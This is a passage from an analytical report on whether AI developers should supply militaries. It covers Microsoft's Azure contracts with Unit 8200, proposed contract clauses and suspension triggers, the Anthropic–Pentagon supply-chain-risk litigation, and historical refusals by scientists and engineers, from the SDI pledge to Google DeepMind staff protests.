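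For the sample offer, the developer should analyze each war the Pentagon is fighting rather than rely on one judgment about the Pentagon in general. A model that lets an army strike five times as many targets might end one war sooner but wreck a ceasefire in another. If a contract is signed in peacetime, the developer should do a new analysis when a war begins.

The analysis can also lead a developer to help one side. B4Ukraine's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine* calls on companies to publicly support Ukraine's democracy and territorial integrity. A developer that reached the same view could supply Ukraine's army and still be doing due diligence if it also checked how the army used the model.

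Under the guide, companies should also plan their exit before they need it and consider whom it would hurt. Suppose a unit uses the model to rank proposed targets and to check each one against a list of hospitals. If the developer withdraws the model overnight, the unit may keep striking without the check. A better plan is to withdraw target ranking first and leave the hospital check running until the unit has a replacement.

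### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a large company with a human rights program can miss a serious problem. In May 2025, after employees raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there. Fortune noted that the company neither named the firm nor released its report.

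On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a very different account. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021 and won his support for a plan. The unit then allegedly used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) adds that, according to sources in the unit, Israeli authorities used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and reportedly to blackmail and detain people in the West Bank.

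Microsoft had warned in May that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. But these calls were reportedly stored in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. Microsoft couldn't see them because it had promised not to look at its customers' content, and it kept that promise in its second review. Covington & Burling, the law firm that ran the review, used only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails.

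Those records were enough to support parts of the Guardian's story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

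Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the story, but Microsoft took 50 days to act. According to the Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. The shutdown therefore may not have ended the surveillance, but the principles require a company to stop its own contribution even if the harm continues elsewhere.

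Much of Microsoft's business with the Israeli defense ministry has continued, including software, professional services, cloud services and AI for translation. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) cites at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military, and adds that Azure has supported software behind the permits that control Palestinians' movement. The number of subscriptions proves little, because some may only provide email for a supply depot, but it does show how much Microsoft would have to check. Human Rights Watch and five other groups had asked it to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities.

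Microsoft declared the inquiry over in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises better checks before national security contracts, clearer guidance for staff, and reviews when a conflict changes. Employees can already report concerns anonymously through a new channel. The Decoder points out in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* that nobody examined the data itself and that the summary doesn't mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects that the summary leaves open whether the calls helped the army choose targets, offers no remedy and sets no deadlines. In 2025, more than 26% of shareholder votes backed a proposal for a report on the company's due diligence. Shareholders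 will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026.

Whether Microsoft contributed to the harm or was only linked to it depends largely on what it knew. If its managers understood in 2021 that the unit would store a whole population's calls, Microsoft contributed for years. If the unit hid its purpose, it is more accurate to say that Microsoft was only linked to the harm until August 2025. Human Rights Watch argues that years of reports about Israeli surveillance gave Microsoft ample reason to look harder much earlier. This is persuasive because a surveillance unit deserves more scrutiny than a warehouse operator.

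Cloud providers bill for storage, so Microsoft could also have noticed how much data was being stored without listening to any calls. The Guardian's headline referred to "a million calls an hour". If each recording took up one megabyte, that rate would add 24 terabytes a day. A large bill gives the provider a reason to ask what the files contain, though it doesn't prove that they are calls, since drone video would also take up a lot of space.

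### Checking the Pentagon before signing

A developer considering the sample offer should ask about the unit that will use the model, as well as the department that pays for it. The developer needs answers it can compare with documents, since general assurances about the law won't help much.

| Question for the Pentagon | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Which units will use the model, and in which operations? | A list of units, with written notice before anyone adds one |
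| When did someone last check the entries for schools and hospitals near likely targets? | Dates of the checks, and a sample compared with recent satellite images |
| Who confirms a target that the model has ranked highly, and how long does that take? | The written procedure, and timings from an exercise |
| Whose messages will the model summarize, and who receives the summaries? | Rules on storing and sharing them, and the latest inspector's audit |
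| What did the unit change after its last mistaken strike? | The investigation, and proof that the unit made the changes |

The question about schools and hospitals is there because of the strike on the school in Minab. A more accurate model wouldn't correct an out-of-date entry unless somebody gave it newer information.

The developer should also hear from people its customer could harm. It can consult doctors, aid workers and local journalists who have investigated earlier strikes, even though it can't visit a village that the army may bomb. The Guardian's reporters learned about Unit 8200 from people outside Microsoft, and outsiders may again be the first to notice a problem.

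### Clauses and triggers

The contract should name the permitted uses and require the Pentagon to report new ones. It should also require a log of which unit used the model, for which function and how often. The log needn't include messages or targets. If the Pentagon expects 2,000 summaries of intercepted messages a day and the log shows 200,000, the developer has good reason to suspect bulk surveillance.

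Someone with a security clearance also has to examine a sample of the content, because counting queries won't reveal a hospital on a target list. If the Pentagon won't give the developer's own staff access, the two sides could agree on an independent inspector, such as a retired military lawyer. The inspector could tell the board only whether the unit had kept to the contract, but that would be better than what Microsoft had.

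The company should decide in advance what would make it suspend service. Otherwise, executives will have to decide whether to do so under pressure from the customer, the staff and the press. The time periods below are suggestions.

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use far above the expected volume, or by a new unit | Demand an explanation within five days | The cleared staff member who reviews the logs |
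| A new war, or a major change in an existing one | Repeat the assessment within 30 days | A review committee outside the sales team |
| Credible evidence that the model helped with an unlawful strike | Suspend target ranking after 72 hours' notice, pending an inquiry | The review committee |
| The Pentagon withholds the logs or bars the inspector | Suspend the function that nobody can check | The review committee |
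| A pattern of unlawful strikes, and no improvement within 90 days | End the contract, with a planned handover | The board |

The notice period keeps the developer from switching off a model in the middle of a rescue. Suspending one function at a time lets maintenance continue while the developer and the customer argue about targeting. The committee needs enough members with security clearances to understand the evidence, and none of its members should earn a bonus from the contract. Engineers working with the unit should be able to contact the committee directly.

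Lawfare describes Microsoft's decision as a private "kill switch" on a state's surveillance program. A developer can shut off a model this way only if it runs the model itself. If the Pentagon or a contractor hosts the model, the developer needs a contract clause requiring the host to turn it off, and may never be able to confirm that the host did.

### Where due diligence fails

The customer may refuse inspection. The Pentagon has called negotiating individual uses with a company unworkable, so it is unlikely to welcome an inspector. A developer could reasonably accept that refusal for a tool that handles maintenance records, but with one that ranks targets, it would be selling a dangerous service without being able to check how the customer uses it.

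**Secrecy** can divide a company even when the customer cooperates. An employee in another country may hold a clearance from that country's government and have no right to tell headquarters what the army is doing. Microsoft's plan to review how it handles security clearances outside the United States suggests that it sees this risk. (What classification does to a company's public promises is a separate question.)

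Secrecy also leaves outsiders with little evidence about the frontier developers themselves. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 about the human rights risks of military AI, according to the group's *Global*, which introduces OpenAI's reply. OpenAI answered within a week, and Anthropic had not answered when Amnesty published that reply. Under the principles, companies should both respect human rights and show that they do, though Anthropic's silence doesn't prove that it does no checks.

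Victims have little chance of **a remedy in court**. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning the flights on which the CIA secretly took them to places where interrogators tortured them. The judges held, by six votes to five, that the case would risk exposing state secrets. A developer working for its own government may get similar protection, so a lack of lawsuits wouldn't show that it has done no harm. If it wants victims to have a remedy, it will probably have to offer one voluntarily, for instance by giving its records to investigators and helping to pay for medical care.

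**European law** regulates civilian AI more strictly than military AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that suppliers sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a model that the developer also sells to the public still falls under the Act's civilian rules, but those rules don't govern what an army does with its own version. A piece in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, criticizes the exemption, citing the deaths of schoolgirls in Iran.

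The EU's due diligence directive, which will make some of these checks compulsory for very large companies, has a different gap in that it covers customers much less fully than suppliers. It applies to partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not to the people who use it. It also excludes the distribution of weapons and dual-use goods once a government has authorized their export. A developer could therefore comply with both laws without checking who was killed with the help of its model.

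### Should the government's own legal review be enough?

Someone who trusts democratic institutions could say that most of these checks duplicate work the government already does. The Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders on targets. Inspectors general and congressional committees can see secrets that a company can't. A developer's review committee would know less than these people, and voters couldn't remove it. If eight suppliers each sent an inspector, they would also slow the military down and increase the risk of leaks.

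These are good reasons not to repeat the government's work, and a developer should trust a government with independent courts more than one without them. But a government can have military lawyers and still do what Unit 8200 allegedly did. The reviewer and the user also belong to the same organization, a problem companies avoid by hiring outside auditors to check their accounts. And a weapons review may not cover software that only ranks targets.

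The government's lawyers also can't be expected to know the model's weaknesses as well as its developer does. Since Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, a legal review done in March may cover a model that is no longer in use by June.

Some critics think no amount of checking would be enough for targeting. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain" and to take all steps to keep other military AI from contributing to violations. Refusing to supply AI for the kill chain is a safer rule for a developer that can't inspect anything, although it would also rule out a model that made strikes more accurate.

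A developer can mostly let the government judge whether particular attacks are lawful and concentrate on what it is best placed to check. For a model that handles maintenance paperwork, the Pentagon's own review is probably enough. Before agreeing to supply a model that ranks targets, the developer should confirm that the Pentagon's lawyers reviewed the version it will deliver, tell them about that version's known weaknesses, and require a new review after each major update.

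## Does a developer gain more influence by taking part or by staying out?

The Pentagon has to agree before a developer can read usage logs, send in an inspector or hold back a new version for legal review, so how much a developer can check depends on its influence over the Pentagon. People disagree about whether a developer gains more of that influence by signing a contract or by refusing one.

A supplier can build safeguards into its product and run them itself. It learns how officers use the model, so it can object to practices it has seen firsthand. It can also threaten to leave. Officials may consult it when they write rules, and OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of its own policy and operations staff, frontier developers and cloud providers.

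A company that stays out has no contract to protect, so it can criticize the Pentagon freely. Its refusal may also set a public norm, because rivals have to explain why they accepted terms it turned down. But it knows little about what happens on classified networks and can't fix a fault there.

### Voice needs a believable exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organization that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that complaints work better when the people making them could leave and their departure would hurt the organization.

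Suppose a developer asks the Pentagon to accept a limit that would cost it *K* in lost flexibility. If the Pentagon says no, the developer will leave with probability *x*, and losing it would cost the Pentagon *L*. The Pentagon should accept the limit if

*xL* > *K*

Suppose *K* is $50 million. Losing a sole supplier might cost the Pentagon $300 million, so a 50% chance of that loss is enough to make it accept the limit. With eight suppliers, losing one might cost only $20 million, and the Pentagon should refuse the limit even if the developer is certain to leave. A government can also reduce *x* by making it expensive to leave.

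Hirschman argued that people who stay and object can lose influence. He discussed officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's administration, telling themselves they could do more good inside. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could easily discount them. A developer that objects often but never refuses anything may have its objections discounted too.

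### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic took part earlier than its rivals, and for a while it had the restrictions it wanted in writing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million.

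However, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's strong terms, so it had to trust the Pentagon to obey them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From 4 December, Amodei and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have set a precedent for every other supplier, so *K* was probably much larger than the two exceptions alone would suggest.

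Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

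Claude was then the only frontier model on the classified networks, so Anthropic's threat to leave should have been at its strongest. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, thought this exclusivity gave Anthropic leverage but also "exploitable pressure points". Amodei had also promised to help the Pentagon switch suppliers without disruption. That was the decent thing to do for troops who relied on Claude, but it gave up most of Anthropic's bargaining power because it made losing Anthropic much less harmful to the Pentagon.

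The way Anthropic offered exceptions may also have hurt it. Michael said that at the December meeting Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But an exception that requires a phone call during a battle resembles a veto. A developer should define its limits by type of use and settle any exceptions in advance.

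Negotiations continued after the refusal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "we are very close here". *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described the recent talks as productive and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. No deal followed, but in April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the model that the National Security Agency could use despite the ban. This suggests that a developer's influence depends more on having something scarce to offer than on being a supplier.

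### What the others agreed to

xAI signed first. According to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, it reportedly agreed in the week of the deadline to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, published extracts the next day and announced stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. Google's agreement followed in May. The Pentagon wanted the same lawful-use clause from all of them.

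| Developer | Obtained in writing | Technical control | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Two exclusions, whatever the law permits | Training each new version, but no access after delivery | That users obey the exclusions |
| xAI, since February 2026 | Reportedly no restrictions beyond the law | Not public | Nearly everything, as far as outsiders can tell |
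| OpenAI, since February 2026 | "All lawful purposes", with exclusions, and a right to terminate for breach | Cloud-only delivery, its own classifiers, cleared staff | How the Pentagon reads "lawful" and "intentionally", and whether it accepts OpenAI's use of its controls |
| Google, since May 2026 | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" | Not public | Nearly everything, as far as outsiders can tell |

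Anthropic prohibited some uses even if they were legal, but it could not check whether users complied. OpenAI accepted weaker wording on weapons in return for running the model itself. It criticized other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and the California court's account of Claude shows that the criticism was fair. OpenAI's trade is better for a developer that fears secret misuse and worse for one that fears uses the Pentagon openly considers legal. A classifier can detect those uses, but the contract may give OpenAI no right to stop them.

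The best evidence for taking part is the amendment of 2 March, which banned deliberately tracking Americans through purchased data. But outsiders deserve some of the credit, because the change followed a public backlash, and Anthropic's refusal had given critics something to compare the first version with. The Pentagon also needed a replacement for Claude that week, so it had an unusually strong reason to please OpenAI.

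OpenAI's influence had limits even then. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and it said Anthropic should not be designated. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, one day after the amendment.

### The penalty for refusing

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

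The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that officials had illegally retaliated against it for criticizing them. The government had warned that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It later retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. Lin also blocked President Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do business with it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal.

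Lin agreed, however, that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a developer from punishment but doesn't entitle it to a contract on its own terms.

The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models that never change.

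Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so she read "manipulate" as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion. She thought Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different threat. Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's definition would cover almost any software company that issues updates.

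The two courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court, in the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and that the Pentagon had still expanded its work with the company. On this account, the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and punished the company only after it refused a contract term. Under either account, a developer that hopes to have influence as a supplier risks punishment, for criticizing the Pentagon if Lin is right or for refusing its terms if the appeals court is right.

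On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of defense contracts. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

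### When a safeguard counts as a security risk

People who favor taking part say a supplier can keep control of its model's safeguards, but the appeals court treated that kind of control as a reason to exclude a supplier. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it describes the definitions accurately.

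By those definitions, OpenAI has more power to manipulate its model than Anthropic had. Anthropic could change Claude only by training a new version, which the Pentagon would test before using. OpenAI runs its model on its own cloud and can update the classifiers while officers are working. But the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's controls. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. OpenAI can therefore keep its safeguards as long as the Pentagon doesn't mind them, and they are least secure when they block something the Pentagon really wants to do.

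The government has a legitimate worry. Katsas wrote of constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A developer can reduce the risk of sudden shutdowns by having its classifiers alert a reviewer instead of cutting off the model mid-operation. The alert would come too late to prevent the first misuse, but it could help prevent later ones.

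Under the sample offer, the developer could lose more from being designated a supply-chain risk than it would earn from the contract. Suppose 5% of its $10 billion in revenue comes from companies that use its model in their defense contracts. A designation could cost it $500 million a year, five times what the Pentagon would pay. The developer could ask for a clause stating that enforcing the agreed limits, or declining to renew, is not a supply-chain risk. The clause might not bind a future defense secretary, but it would be useful evidence in court. A developer that stays out could still be designated, because the 2018 law also covers products that reach the Pentagon through its contractors.

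### Could developers bargain together?

A developer that is easy to replace has little leverage, but the Pentagon can't easily replace every frontier developer at once. Just Security urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to join Anthropic in rejecting unrestricted access, because the scarcity of frontier models gives developers leverage only if they act together. Joint action would also weaken the threat of a designation. Hegseth could exclude one company because he had others, but excluding all of them would leave him with much worse models.

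The first obstacle to a joint refusal is that each company gains by breaking ranks. xAI had reportedly signed before Anthropic's deadline. A single defector with a good enough model can undo the refusal. If each of four developers has an independent 90% chance of holding firm, all four do so 66% of the time. With eight developers, this falls to 43%.

**Competition law** is the second obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on their terms of sale. In 1983, lawyers paid by Washington, D.C., to defend poor people jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would give their clients a better defense. Courts might be more lenient with an agreement about surveillance than with one about pay. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's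 argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Executives who privately agreed to refuse "all lawful purposes" terms would take a serious legal risk.

Joint lobbying and joint arguments in court are safer ways for developers to act together, because the law generally protects them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from four technology trade associations, and another from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities. Developers could also lobby together for a law on purchased data, or each publish its own limits without agreeing on them first. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor agreements among companies and gives the companies some protection from competition law, but the Pentagon is unlikely to sponsor an agreement that works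 against its own interests.

A developer can also get some of the benefit alone, through a contract that entitles it to any stronger limit the Pentagon later grants a rival. OpenAI had a similar aim when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to everyone. If several suppliers had such a clause, they could all claim a stronger limit that one of them won, though a lawyer should check that the clause itself doesn't restrict competition.

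A joint refusal is also harder to defend in a democracy than one company's refusal, because the government could no longer buy elsewhere. Jointly refusing to help with mass surveillance of citizens would be easier to justify than jointly refusing all military work, and either would be easier to justify if the companies promised to accept whatever Congress decided.

### What would count as evidence

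The events of 2026 are weak evidence about the influence a developer gains by staying out, because Anthropic was a supplier that wanted to remain one. On 5 March Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked internal memo that had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". A company that hopes to supply the Pentagon again is less free to criticize it or its suppliers than one that never wanted the work.

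The case for taking part would be much stronger if a supplier blocked a use the Pentagon wanted and still kept its contract. It would also be stronger if the planned working group changed a Pentagon rule in a way officials had initially resisted. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI's exclusions disappeared at the next renewal, or if the Pentagon designated OpenAI for enforcing them.

The best evidence that refusing gains influence would be a law adopting Anthropic's two limits or a new Pentagon contract with Anthropic that included them. OpenAI's amendment is already weak evidence, if Anthropic's example helped produce it. The case for refusing would be weaker if the Pentagon used other companies' models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and neither Congress nor the remaining suppliers objected.

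Secrecy makes most of these results hard to observe. Outsiders don't know whether Google or xAI obtained exclusions, whether unpublished clauses weaken the ones OpenAI released, or how the last drafts Michael and Amodei exchanged differed from OpenAI's terms. They also don't know whether OpenAI's classifiers have ever caught a forbidden use. A record of no violations would be ambiguous, because officers might have respected the limits, never wanted to cross them, or crossed them without the classifiers detecting it. OpenAI could ask the Pentagon to let it publish how many requests its classifiers flagged each year and how many of those it stopped, without describing any of them.

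## What organised refusals by scientists and engineers have achieved

Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to refuse military work together, but their employees can sign a joint letter refusing it. Scientists and engineers have organised such refusals for decades, with mixed results. A useful comparison of these refusals covers who refused what and on what grounds, how many people joined, what they lost by refusing, and what changed afterwards.

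### The missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in space and on the ground, coordinated by software. In 1985 the program's managers invited David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, to join a panel on that software for $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent them eight short essays explaining why.

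Parnas had advised the US Navy on aircraft software for years, and said he had no general objection to defense research. His argument was about software:

1. The programmers could not know what they were programming for, because the Soviet Union would choose the missiles, decoys and tactics.
2. Large programs always contain errors, and become dependable only after people have used them in real conditions and repaired them.
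3. Nobody could test this program realistically without a nuclear war.
4. The war might last less than an hour, which would leave no time for repairs.
5. The United States could therefore never trust the shield enough to give up its missiles.

Better programming methods would not solve this. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but here the specification would be partly guesswork. If the software ran to ten million lines, with one undiscovered error in every 10,000 lines, it would still contain 1,000 errors when it was used in battle.

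The rest of the panel disagreed. In December it reported that the software was feasible if the designers abandoned tight central control. Separate groups of weapons would mostly act alone, so a failure in one would not disable the others. Parnas replied that the groups would still have to share data, and that copies of the same program would share the same mistakes. Other supporters pointed to the telephone network, an enormous system that rarely failed. But engineers had improved that network through decades of daily use, and a faulty software update still crippled AT&T's long-distance service for nine hours in January 1990.

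The best reply to Parnas was that a shield could deter an attack without being perfect or even well understood. A Soviet general who thought it might stop half his missiles would have less reason to launch them. Parnas's argument is therefore stronger against Reagan's original promise than against a modest shield meant to make an attacker unsure of success. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with him on the software, finding a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

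Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that Californian computer scientists had founded a few years earlier, took the reliability argument to the public. In October 1985 it helped stage a debate at MIT in which Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced two members of the panel. The group's members did not have to refuse anything. Its main contribution was to provide experts who could explain to reporters and congressional staff why the software was a problem.

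In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists had signed, including 15 Nobel laureates and more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments. Its stated grounds were that a reliable missile shield was not feasible and that a limited one would speed up the arms race.

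Most signers had never sought the SDI money they refused, and SDI's managers still had more university proposals than they could fund. For 1987, Congress gave the program about $3.2 billion of the $4.8 billion the Pentagon had requested. The scientists probably helped make that cut respectable, but Congress was also trying to reduce the deficit, and the program's budget still grew. SDI lasted until 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

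### Pledges on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. They asked governments to act but made no commitments about their own work, so they gave up almost nothing by signing. No treaty has banned these weapons.

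The boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, was much smaller but produced a result within days. In February 2018 KAIST opened a military AI center with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and a newspaper reported that the center would help develop autonomous weapons. On 4 April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He made the promise, and they ended the boycott on 9 April.

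The boycott gained a public promise from KAIST about weapons that act alone, but KAIST said it had never intended to build them. If so, the boycott may have prevented nothing. The center also stayed open, and the boycott did not change its plans for AI to help commanders make decisions.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. More than 2,400 people and 160 organizations had signed by its launch, promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, signed as an organization, though Google itself did not. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed.

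In April 2026 Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The pledge had several gaps that made this possible:

- It bound only those who signed. A person's signature could not commit an employer, and a laboratory's could not commit its parent company.
- It covered weapons that kill without a human decision. A model that ranks targets for a commander falls outside it.
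- It did not define "support". A general-purpose model is not a weapon, and a contract can leave autonomous weapons unmentioned without prohibiting them.
- It had no inspector or penalty, and did not specify what signers should do if their employer changed course.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the agreement, rejects the third excuse in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), arguing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks people are supporting autonomous weapons if they keep improving a model for a military that wants them after their company has given up its right to restrict use. He wants those who signed the pledge to explain how staying is consistent with it, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit. This is fair to ask of executives who signed, though someone who works on weather forecasting could honestly read "support" more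 narrowly.

A better pledge would commit its signers to a specific action. An engineer could promise to resign within 90 days if their employer supplied a model for weapons that attack without human approval.

### Google and OpenAI in 2026

In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on 27 February, then strengthened the surveillance clause after a backlash from employees and others. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March, objecting that the company had announced the deal before defining the safeguards.

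Google DeepMind's staff had already protested in May 2024, when about 200 of them, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging it to drop military contracts, according to Nover in GZERO Media. Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead, to try to stop Google from serving immigration agencies. A month later he turned to the Pentagon negotiations.

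Turner thought Google could ignore losing 100 engineers but not a few stars, or perhaps even one, so he concentrated on Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal, and in March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had also recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief. The New York Times then reported that the brief had added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018 after the staff revolt over Project Maven.

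Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review sensitive contracts. The proposal was part of a 25-page counteroffer that Turner had written on his days off. The sales side would hold two of the body's seven seats, and no review could delay a deal by more than ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any such decision. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the counteroffer to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months.

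Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign the deal. In late April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Turner signed their request, although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line. News of the deal broke on 27 April, and he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had agreed to modify its safety filters for the government. He says the contract's language on ethics is not binding.

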